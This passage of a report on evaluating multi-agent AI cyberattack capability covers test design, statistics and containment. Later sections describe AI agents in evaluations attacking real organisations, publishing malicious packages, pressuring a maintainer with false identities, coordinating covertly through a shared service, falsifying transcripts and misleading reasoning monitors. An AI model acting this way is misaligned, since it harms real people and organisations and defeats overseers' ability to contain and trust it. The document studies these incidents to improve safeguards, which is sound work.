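| Two hours | 32% | 44% | 46% | +12 | +2 | +14 |

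In the first row, the parallelism gain is 44 − 50 = −6 and the communication gain is 56 − 44 = +12, so the team leads the single agent by 6 points. With equal cost, the single agent scores highest. With equal time, the team leads the single agent by 14 points, but three agents that never communicate would lead it by 12.

A team and a single agent should be compared at equal cost or over equal time, depending on who will use the results. A security company that charges a fixed price for a test cares about cost, while a defender who needs ten hours to close a weakness cares about what an attacker can do in ten hours. Qi and colleagues gave their team and single agent the same elapsed time, which allows the team to use several times as many tokens.

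Giving systems the same maximum budget doesn't ensure that they use the same amount, as David and Gervais's study showed. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but report coordination overheads of 58% for independent agents and 515% for hybrid teams, relative to a single agent. One remedy is to restart any agent that stops early, each time with a fresh context window, until it succeeds or uses up its budget.

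Evaluators can also measure success at several budgets without running a separate test for each one. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran agents with a generous budget, then calculated the success rate at each smaller budget by counting only the successes that had cost less than that amount. On Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded 76.1% of the time within $0.80 and 86.4% within $2.10.

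The method works for these agents because they were not told their budgets. An orchestrator told that it has less money may start fewer workers, so evaluators would need to rerun its team at each budget.

### Tasks that separate the explanations

The tasks should vary in three ways, because each one gives a team a different opportunity to help:

| Feature | First version | Second version | Expected advantage of a team |
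|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence between stages | One chain of machines in a fixed order | Three branches whose findings agents have to combine | Larger on the branches |
| Number of targets | One network | Twenty similar networks | Larger with twenty, mostly without communication |
| Simultaneous action | Agents can act in any order | Two offices need separate decisions during the same ten minutes | Larger when both offices need attention |

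Combining the two versions of each feature gives eight kinds of task. Evaluators should report the gains for each kind separately, because an average can hide large differences, as it did in Kim and colleagues' study.

The pattern of results across tasks also helps to check why the coordinated system leads. If it leads only on branching networks, that would again suggest that shared findings are the reason. If it leads by the same amount on all eight kinds of task, the reason may just be a better prompt or better tools.

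A test with twenty networks should score each arrangement of agents by how many of the networks it breaks into. Nearly every arrangement would look successful if breaking into one network were enough. On the harder kinds of task, designers should adjust the difficulty until a single agent succeeds roughly 30% to 70% of the time, which leaves room for a team to do better or worse.

The branching tasks need one more control, a single agent that receives the findings from all three branches at the start. Anthropic used a similar control in its experiment with hidden facts. If this agent usually completes the task and the team doesn't, the team is failing to find or share information. If neither completes it, better communication probably wouldn't help.

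That second outcome is plausible. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) summarises Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which agents had to combine information spread among them. The agents exchanged the right information but often failed to work out the answer from it.

### Team size and the mix of models

Evaluators can test the effect of team size by dividing a fixed token budget among different numbers of agents. For example, 32 million tokens could go to one agent or be split evenly among two, four, or eight. A second series of runs could give every agent 8 million tokens regardless of team size, which would show what an attacker gains by paying for more agents.

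*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) shows why the choice of measure matters. In its tests of agents building web applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as teams grew. Tokens per agent can fall because each agent has a smaller share of the job, so the minimum doesn't show that eight agents are the most economical choice.

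Larger groups can also overload the test system. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They checked it up to 30 times a second, and in one run they submitted 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. An evaluator who saw only the final score might conclude that the agents lacked skill, so test records should include rejected requests and time spent waiting.

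To test a mix of models, evaluators need four groups: all model X, all model Y, half X and half Y, and the stronger model directing the weaker one. They should compare these groups at equal cost, since the two models may have different prices per token.

A test should also compare each mixed team with independent parallel runs of the same mix. Suppose X alone succeeds 40% of the time, and a mix of X and Y succeeds 50% of the time without communication and 52% with it. Mixing then accounts for ten of the twelve percentage points gained, and communication for two.

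### Removing one part at a time

An ablation removes a component to see how much it contributed. Kim and colleagues describe their set of arrangements as a structural ablation. A fuller version would start with one working team and remove its direct messages, shared memory and orchestrator one at a time.

The next table continues the invented example, with 30 million tokens for every version:

| Version of the team | Success rate |
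|---|---|
| Complete | 56% |
| No direct messages | 55% |
| No shared memory | 54% |
| Neither | 44% |
| Filler text in place of both | 38% |

Messages and shared memory can replace each other, because an agent that can't send a message can post the same finding to the shared memory. An evaluator who removed only one component at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters much. Removing both turns the team into independent parallel runs and lowers its score by 12 points.

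Agents that stop communicating also save tokens, which they can use on the task. In the last row, they instead receive meaningless text of the same length as the messages, so they use the same number of tokens without the benefits of communication. In this example, the content of the messages adds 18 points (56 − 38) and the tokens they use take away 6 (44 − 38), for a net gain of 12 from communication.

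Evaluators would have to tell the agents to ignore the filler. If a component such as a message board is missing, they would also have to remove any mention of it from the agents' instructions, or the agents might waste steps looking for it.

Testing the orchestrator means replacing it, because something has to start the workers. A short program could give the same opening assignments each time and then forward every finding to every worker. If the team does just as well, the orchestrator's decisions after the opening added nothing. Zhu and colleagues came close to this test when they ran their specialists in random order, and the success rate fell to a thirteenth of what it had been.

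### Introducing faults

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how a system responds. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems by altering agents' instructions, rewriting their outputs, and repeating or misdirecting their messages. Its robustness score is the number of tasks a system completes with a fault divided by the number it completes without one.

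The systems' results differed widely when the researchers corrupted a plan so that no agent could carry it out. MetaGPT, which writes software in a fixed sequence of steps, kept 44% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5. Table-Critic, whose agents repeatedly criticise and revise an answer, kept more than 89% with either model. But MetaGPT kept over 93% of its successes when messages were duplicated or went to the wrong agents, because ordinary software filtered them out.

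Table-Critic's loop of criticism may explain the difference in results, but MetaGPT wrote programs while Table-Critic answered questions about tables. Comparing the designs properly would require both systems to attempt the same tasks.

The robustness score can also overstate a fault's effect when researchers run each task only once, as Jia and colleagues did. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of completing each task. If it repeats the tasks it completed, without any faults, it will complete only about 80% of them again. A robustness score of 75% would then mean that the fault lowered the completion rate by about five percentage points, not 25. Researchers could detect this by running the tasks a second time without faults.

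One result shows how hard it can be to define robustness. The researchers told Table-Critic's judge to trust another agent unconditionally, then corrupted that agent's reasoning. The system kept 6% of its successes with GPT-5 and 71% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-5 mostly obeyed the instruction not to check and DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it. The test therefore measures obedience to a bad instruction more than the ability to notice another agent's mistake. A cyber test would be more informative if it left the instructions unchanged and made one agent's report wrong.

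*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined faults in messages between agents. The study covered 100 tasks from software development, office work and websites, with more than 29,000 runs, some with faults and some without. In two of the three workflows, evidence could reach the final decision by only one route. The third, called Flat, sent a second copy directly to the agent making the decision. With faults, Flat succeeded 53.0% of the time and the other two about 3%.

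Flat's advantage came almost entirely from that second copy, which the fault did not affect. A team that relies on one shared message board lacks this protection if the board fails. Zhou and colleagues found that protective measures stopped working once a fault affected every route to the evidence.

They also found that agents often fail to notice missing information. When part of a message was missing, 76.2% of failures gave no immediate sign that anything had gone wrong, compared with 20.7% when records were complete. In the accounting-firm example, a report from Agent B without the login details would look like an ordinary report.

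*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that an error becomes more convincing each time an agent relays it. It proposes altering a correct output from an earlier run, inserting the altered version where one agent hands work to another, and recording where the error goes.

A cyber evaluation could start with four faults:

| Fault | What it would reveal |
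|---|---|
| A worker stops | Whether anyone notices and takes over its job |
| The orchestrator stops | Whether the team depends on one agent |
| A worker reports a false finding | Whether others check it before acting |
| A report arrives incomplete | Whether the recipient asks for the rest |

Each fault should occur early in some runs and late in others. In one set of tasks used by Zhou and colleagues, agents could often recover a lost observation by looking again, but not evidence lost at the final handover, when they had stopped looking.

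If evaluators inject faults into the team, they should inject equivalent faults into the single agent. They could interrupt it and make it restart from its notes, or insert into those notes the same false finding they gave the team. Otherwise, a team that survives losing one of its four agents would look more robust than a single agent whose robustness nobody tested.

Jia and colleagues also measure the stages of recovery. Suppose evaluators introduce 100 faults. The agents respond to 60 (a 60% response rate), correct 45 of those 60 (a 75% local repair rate), and complete the task in 36 of those 60 (a 60% final success rate after a response). The final success rate leaves out the 40 faults that no agent responded to, so evaluators should also report success across all 100.

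### Measures and how they can mislead

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Validated success | A program confirms the objective, and the records show how the agents reached it | Agents can find a shortcut to the flag |
| Time to objective | Elapsed time until validated success | Leaving out failures favours systems that solve only easy tasks |
| Cost per success | Total spending on all runs divided by successes | A system that gives up immediately can look cheap |
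| Duplicated work | Share of actions that repeat another agent's without adding information | Deliberate checks can look like waste |
| Use of shared findings | Share of successes that depended on another agent's finding | Agents can acknowledge a message without using it |
| Recovery | Success after a fault, compared with matched runs without one | A system with few successes to lose can look stable |
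| Detection | Share of runs in which a defender correctly identifies the intrusion | An agent that does nothing is hard to detect |

A captured flag does not prove that an agent exploited a vulnerability. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts at 240 capture-the-flag challenges. The records showed an exploit behind only 62% to 87% of the captured flags, depending on the benchmark. Agents could also read an exposed flag, remember a published solution or guess. Requiring evidence of an exploit lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed the models' ranking considerably.

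The stricter rule can also reject legitimate work. Human reviewers judged that the agent had worked out the flag in 115 of the 127 cases where the flag first appeared in an agent's reasoning. Evaluators should therefore report both scores. Milner and colleagues' method already suits teams because it merges the actions of a planner and its workers into one chronological sequence.

If the validator is itself a language model, evaluators need to test it too. Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, studied a system with an orchestrator, an executor and a validator, and assessed whether the validator was consistent and based its decisions on the evidence. They warn that success rates can hide costly retries and misread results.

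A judge that awards partial credit may also rank a different system first than a count of solved challenges would. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, but the judge gave Pro the higher average score for the quality of its work. Partial credit can help explain a failure, but it shouldn't determine which arrangement ranks first.

Cost per success can mislead even more. In Kassianik and colleagues' results on Cybench, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success, $0.42, because it refused 106 of 117 attempts and so spent almost nothing. It succeeded in 9.4% of all 117 attempts, while GPT-5.5 succeeded 94.1% of the time at $1.16 per success.

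Average cost per success also doesn't show how much each additional success costs. Raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased its average only from $1.03 to $1.45. But the roughly four additional challenges it solved cost another $18.45, or about $4.60 each.

Median time to objective can also mislead if it counts only successful runs. Suppose one arrangement solves 30% of tasks, each in one hour. Another solves the same tasks equally fast, and a further 40% in five hours each. Its median time is five hours, so it looks slower, although it was never slower on any task. Reporting the share of all runs that have succeeded by each hour avoids this problem.

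Kim and colleagues measure redundancy by the similarity between agents' outputs. Two agents that test the same exploit separately will score as redundant, even if the second test caught an error. A better measure would count repeated actions, excluding those that an agent labelled as checks before starting them. Agents could exploit this by labelling everything a check, so someone would have to review a sample of the labels.

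The number of messages is weak evidence of whether agents used them. Evaluators can trace a success back through the records to see which agent found each necessary fact, but not whether the others would have found it anyway. To test that, they could rewind a run to just before an important message arrived, withhold the message, and let the agents continue several times. If the agents succeed as often as they do with the message, it was unnecessary.

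Few cyber evaluations include an active defender. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes tests on a live network of several machines, each running endpoint protection software that looks for signs of attack. A fuller test would add a person or an AI system that investigates alerts and can disconnect machines.

The defender should not know which arrangement is attacking, or whether any attack is under way. Some sessions should contain no attack, so that a defender that always raises the alarm does not get a perfect score. The most useful single figure is the share of attack runs that reach the objective before the defender stops them. It penalises both a team that is noisy enough to be caught and an agent that stays hidden by doing nothing.

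### How many runs are enough

Suppose a single agent succeeds 50% of the time and a team 60%. Evaluators usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If every run is independent, the number needed for each arrangement is:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

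Here *p*₁ is 0.5, *p*₂ is 0.6 and *p̄* is their average, 0.55. The result is 387, or about 390 runs per arrangement. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 runs per arrangement, while a rise from 50% to 80% takes 39.

Runs on the same target are not independent, because an agent that fails once on a hard target will probably fail there again. With *m* runs per target and a correlation of ρ between them, evaluators have to multiply the number of runs by:

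1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With ten runs per target and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7. Each arrangement then needs about 1,430 runs, spread over 143 targets.

The correlation may be even higher than 0.3. David and Gervais' results for individual programs imply correlations of roughly 0.66 with source code and 0.50 without it. At 0.50, the number of runs required per arrangement rises to about 2,130.

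These figures assume that each arrangement faces different targets. Using the same targets for all of them reduces the number, because much of the effect of a hard target cancels out. If *c* is the correlation between runs by different arrangements on the same target, the multiplier becomes:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ − *mc*

| Design, with ten runs per target and ρ = 0.3 | Multiplier | Runs per arrangement | Targets per arrangement |
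|---|---|---|---|
| Different targets | 3.7 | about 1,430 | 143 |
| Same targets, *c* = 0.2 | 1.7 | about 660 | 66 |
| Same targets, *c* = 0.3 | 0.7 | about 270 | 27 |

The last row applies only if the team's advantage is about the same on every target. A team that helps on branching networks and hurts on chains would have a lower *c*, so the middle row is a safer guide. Evaluators can estimate both correlations from a small pilot before deciding how many targets to build.

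Testing more targets with fewer runs on each is usually a better use of money. With *c* = 0.2, three runs on each of 129 targets give the same power as ten runs on each of 66. This takes 387 runs per arrangement instead of about 660, but requires building 63 more targets.

Each run of a communicating team counts as one observation, however many agents the team has, because the agents' results depend on one another. A single good message can make all of them succeed. Suppose a five-agent team is run 40 times, each time on a different target, and succeeds in half the runs. The margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. Counting each agent separately would give 200 observations and reduce the margin to about 7 points, making the result look more certain than it is.

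A group of independent agents also counts as one observation when evaluators keep only its best result. Evaluators can instead use the individual runs to estimate the group's success rate. If an agent succeeds in four of ten runs on a target, there are 120 ways to choose three of those runs, and in 20 of them all three runs failed. The estimated success rate for three parallel agents is therefore 100/120, or 83%. The 120 combinations reuse the same ten runs, so they don't count as 120 observations.

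Zhou and colleagues estimated uncertainty with the bootstrap. They repeatedly drew whole tasks at random, which kept related runs together, and recalculated the results 10,000 times. David and Gervais did the same with targets. Zhou and colleagues also randomly swapped the two conditions' labels within tasks to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they observed.

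Three budgets and eight kinds of task give 24 comparisons for each gain, and with a 5% risk of a false positive in each, one or two may look significant by chance. Evaluators should choose the main comparison in advance and adjust the statistics for the others to account for the number of comparisons. Communication gain at equal tokens would be a sensible main comparison. Evaluators should also run the arrangements in random order, so that a change in the model or a network fault on one day doesn't affect only one of them.

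The total cost depends mainly on the targets. Testing three arrangements with 660 runs each would cost about $330,000 at $168 per run, the typical cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range, but about $20,000 at $10 per run, the average for AISI's smaller tasks. Evaluators could measure the gains on cheaper tasks and use a few runs on a large range to check for very large differences.

### What studies have already tried

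Most of the design has a precedent, though much of it comes from outside security:

| Part of the test | Closest precedent | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps | Repeat the test with equal actual cost and elapsed time |
| Choice of tasks | Kim and colleagues used six existing benchmarks | Build tasks that vary three features separately |
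| Ablations | Kim and colleagues compared arrangements with and without an orchestrator or peer messages | Remove components together, and replace messages with filler |
| Faults | Jia and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues tested teams outside security | Use faults in a simulated intrusion, with equivalents for a single agent |
| Validated success | Milner and colleagues traced the source of each flag | Trace which agent supplied each necessary finding |
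| Defender | *Autonomous Adversary* included endpoint protection | Add a defender who investigates and responds |
| Statistics | David and Gervais and Zhou and colleagues compared conditions on the same targets or tasks | Use a pilot to set the number of targets in advance |

An evaluator who can run only part of this test should start by comparing the validated success of the three arrangements on the same targets, with the same number of tokens for each arrangement. Ablations and fault tests can explain a gain from communication, but only once that comparison has shown one.

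## How can such tests be run safely, and what should follow from the results?

Evaluators can make these tests much safer by keeping agents off the internet, separating runs completely, setting tasks that can be solved within the rules, and stopping any agent that breaks them. Several organisations tightened these precautions in 2026, after agents they were testing attacked real systems. If a team of agents proves more dangerous than a single agent, the developer should judge the model by the team's results whenever attackers could afford to build a similar team.

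### Nineteen actions outside the test

In July 2026, AISI ran 122 tests of seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. A maintainer spotted the code and refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding.

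| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The nine Mythos 5 runs are 21% of that model's total, but they were not independent, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Agents in some of the separate runs also began to behave like a team, although AISI had not set out to test one. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind.

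AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

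The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. The agents had used a connection that AISI gave them, not broken out of their sandboxes, so a stronger sandbox with the same connection would not have stopped them.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and was ready to resume most of the paused tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

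### Anthropic's four incidents

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. Each time, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The model could in fact reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the test environments.

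In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped after it concluded that the target was real.

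Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It then reran the models from different points in the records, sometimes changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 still took harmful actions when there was clearer evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance in the original incident, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

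Anthropic now says the models behaved this way because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems. A single Claude instance carried out each attack without trying to contact other agents, so a test can cause serious harm even when agents don't coordinate.

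The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the four incidents as a supply-chain problem because they all occurred in environments built by the same partner. Evaluators often reuse an environment for many models and hundreds of runs, so one configuration mistake may affect all of those runs.

### Keeping agents inside the test

Anthropic paused cyber tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations and wrote rules for those organisations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the test environment should by default have no outside connection except to the model. Before an evaluation starts, the evaluator should let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision and confirm that the challenge is solvable. During each run, a monitor should follow the agent's reasoning, actions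 and network activity, and end the run if the agent goes out of scope.

Under these rules, every prompt should also list what the agent may and may not touch, and state limits as commands. If a prompt says "You do not have internet access" but someone has left a connection open, the statement is false, and the agent may decide that the internet it has found is part of the simulation. The command "You should not access the internet" would still apply.

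Clear instructions alone are a weak barrier. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends giving agents few permissions, using credentials that expire quickly, and testing the emergency shutdown procedure.

Newer models seem to stay within limits more often, but not always. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test in which agents given very hard tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. A model may behave differently in situations it identifies as simulated,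 so neither test can replace containment.

These precautions make tests less realistic and more expensive. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. Evaluators can recover some of that realism by copying the tools and websites an agent needs into the closed network. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. At that rate, monitoring would add about $66,000 to the $330,000 estimated in the previous section for a full comparison on a large range.

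### What changes with many agents

A rare failure becomes more likely as a test uses more agents. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of acting outside the test's permitted limits. A test with 660 runs of a four-agent team uses 2,640 agents, so evaluators should expect about 26 to act outside those limits. The number could be much higher if agents copy one another or all receive the same faulty instructions.

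Shared services can also connect runs that evaluators meant to keep apart. Wijk and colleagues explain that in the Hugging Face incident, agents in separate sandboxes downloaded software through the same internal service, which did not keep users' activity separate. Agents noticed traces of one another in the service and used it as a message board. OpenAI has since moved to offline environments and used its own models to look for weaknesses in them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that those models found ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

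An accidental connection can also hide the benefit of communication. In the previous section's example, the team succeeds 56% of the time and independent agents 44%. If the connection lets the "independent" agents share information and reach 52%, the measured gain from communication shrinks from 12 points to 4.

The safest arrangement is to give every run its own copy of each service and delete the copy afterwards. Evaluators could also place a different harmless marker in each run, then search the records of all the other runs for it. If a marker turns up in the wrong run, the two runs are connected. Agents on a team need to communicate, but they can use one channel that the evaluators record and can switch off.

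When agents share a channel, one agent's mistake can spread to the others. If an agent wrongly reports that a task has no permitted solution, its teammates may all start looking for forbidden ones. A monitor that catches one agent acting outside its permitted limits should pause the whole team, because the others may already have received the same idea or the same stolen credentials.

A monitor that examines agents one at a time may also miss a violation that they commit together. One agent might collect names from a public website, a second might write a polite message, and a third might send it. The monitor needs to see the agents' actions in one sequence to recognize this as an attempt to manipulate a real person.

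It also needs rules that an agent's explanation cannot change. Anthropic tested monitors that read models' reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. Its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A rule that blocks any connection to an address outside the range would work regardless of the agent's reasoning.

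### Records that nobody can read in full

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, many of them several million tokens long. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, or roughly 3.75 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read each one. Reading them all would take about 325,000 hours, or more than 160 years of full-time work.

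The three investigators had six days at OpenAI. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, which used about $400,000 in model credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly.

Some of the analysis was wrong. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that their agents were lying but could not rule it out, and Sol had taken part in the attack.

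The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contained falsified records in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board.

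Anthropic's first review had a similar weakness. It used an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set of them, including the run with the fourth incident. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then examined the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged, about 2% of the total, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

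Reading a small random sample of transcripts can show that a behaviour is uncommon, but it will probably miss a single disastrous run. If investigators read 60 of 1,300 transcripts and find no problems, up to about 60 of the full set could still contain one, at 95% confidence.

Evaluators can measure how often an AI reviewer misses violations by adding transcripts with known violations to the set it reviews. If the reviewer finds 45 of 50, it misses about 10% of violations of that kind. Evaluators should also record network traffic and server activity and store the records on machines the agents cannot reach, so they can check an agent's account against evidence it could not alter. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators find the parts of an agent's work that need close attention and check their interpretation against the transcript.

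### When a team crosses the threshold

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber capability if it can either "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at this level.

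Both conditions refer to "the model", but part of OpenAI's evidence came from its browser and operating-system test, in which GPT-6 Astra could direct up to 64 subagents. So OpenAI already counts what a model can do by directing copies of itself among the model's abilities. This seems right, because users can run several agents too.

Earlier versions of two other companies' frameworks took different approaches. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as of September 2025, based its cyber threshold on whether a model would help people with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe expected harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as of May 2025, had no formal cyber threshold but committed the company to keep assessing the risk. Google DeepMind's wording was easier to apply to teams of agents, since an attacker can get that help from one instance of a model or from many.

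The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists possible sources of risk that include models colluding, coordinating badly or coming into conflict with one another. But the code leaves developers to define their own levels of risk, so it does not specify how capable a team of agents has to be before a developer must act.

A threshold that counts teams should include a budget, because otherwise almost any model might look dangerous with enough copies and money. The following figures are invented, and every attempt costs $1,000.

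| Arrangement | Success against a hardened network | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 5% | $20,000 |
| Independent parallel runs | 8% | $12,500 |
| Communicating team | 50% | $2,000 |

An attacker with many similar targets could eventually succeed with any of the three, so a rule based only on whether the model can break in hardly distinguishes between them. Each break-in costs a tenth as much with the team as with a single agent. Only the team would cost less than a threshold of $5,000 per success. The developer should then apply the stricter safeguards to the model, because an attacker will choose the cheaper arrangement.

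The comparison can also help developers choose safeguards. If independent runs cross the threshold, stopping agents from exchanging messages will achieve little, and the developer will have to restrict who can use the model or how much they can use it. If only a communicating team crosses it, the developer could also limit the number of subagents in its products and look for connected activity across conversations. OpenAI has worked on safeguards for GPT-6 Astra that draw on more than one conversation.

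These limits work only if the developer runs the model on its own computers or a host enforces them. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run as many copies as their hardware allows and connect them however they like. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore first test the strongest team of agents it can build, because it cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

### Responsibility for a team that a customer builds

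Suppose the accounting firm's testers use one developer's model to plan the work and another's to carry it out. Neither developer sees the whole operation. The testers choose the number of agents, their tools and their permissions, so only they can test the finished team of agents. They should be responsible for testing it, and for repeating the test after any significant change they make.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes a similar division, arguing that governments should require developers, companies that host models or build products with them, and users to secure the systems they each control. But a problem can arise between two systems. Anthropic wrote instructions assuming there was no internet connection, but the environment Irregular supplied had one. A contract for a test should name one person to check the connection before each evaluation.

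Developers cannot leave all of the testing to customers, because criminals will not test their teams of agents responsibly. Developers can test a few common arrangements of agents themselves and tell customers the size of the largest team they tested. The company that hosts the model can look for many agents working on the same target from connected accounts. It will miss some of them if an attacker spreads the work across several hosts, which is a reason for hosts to share information about attacks.

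### Developers, deployers and outside evaluators

Developers can test a model before anyone else, without its safeguards and with access to its reasoning, and they can fix what they find. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But a developer benefits commercially from a reassuring result, and even a company that investigates openly can be wrong at first, as Anthropic was about the causes of its incidents.

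A deployer, an organisation that uses a model in a product or service, knows which tools and systems its agents can reach. Deployers usually cannot turn off a model's safeguards, and few could afford hundreds of runs on a large cyber range. They can still check whether their own team of agents stops when told to and stays within its permissions. Twenty short runs at $10 each would cost $200, plus staff time.

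Outside evaluators can test several companies' models in the same way and have less reason to favour any of them. Government bodies can also use information that companies lack about national security threats, as AISI argued in its early plans. Companies' 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the EU code both include external evaluations.

RUSI, a British defence and security research institute, found that giving outside evaluators access to powerful models creates poorly understood security risks and that this access lacks adequate standards, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. State-backed hackers might target an evaluator to reach a model without its safeguards. Anthropic's four incidents also began in outside environments.

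Independence is also a matter of degree. METR accepted no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used free credits from OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A body with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about losing invitations.

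Evaluators also need access to the model itself. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts and conversations with staff for an initial eight weeks, and Anthropic had earlier discussed limited access to the relevant models. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind most of the attack, so the investigators could not query it or test how much the message board had helped by rerunning the model without it.
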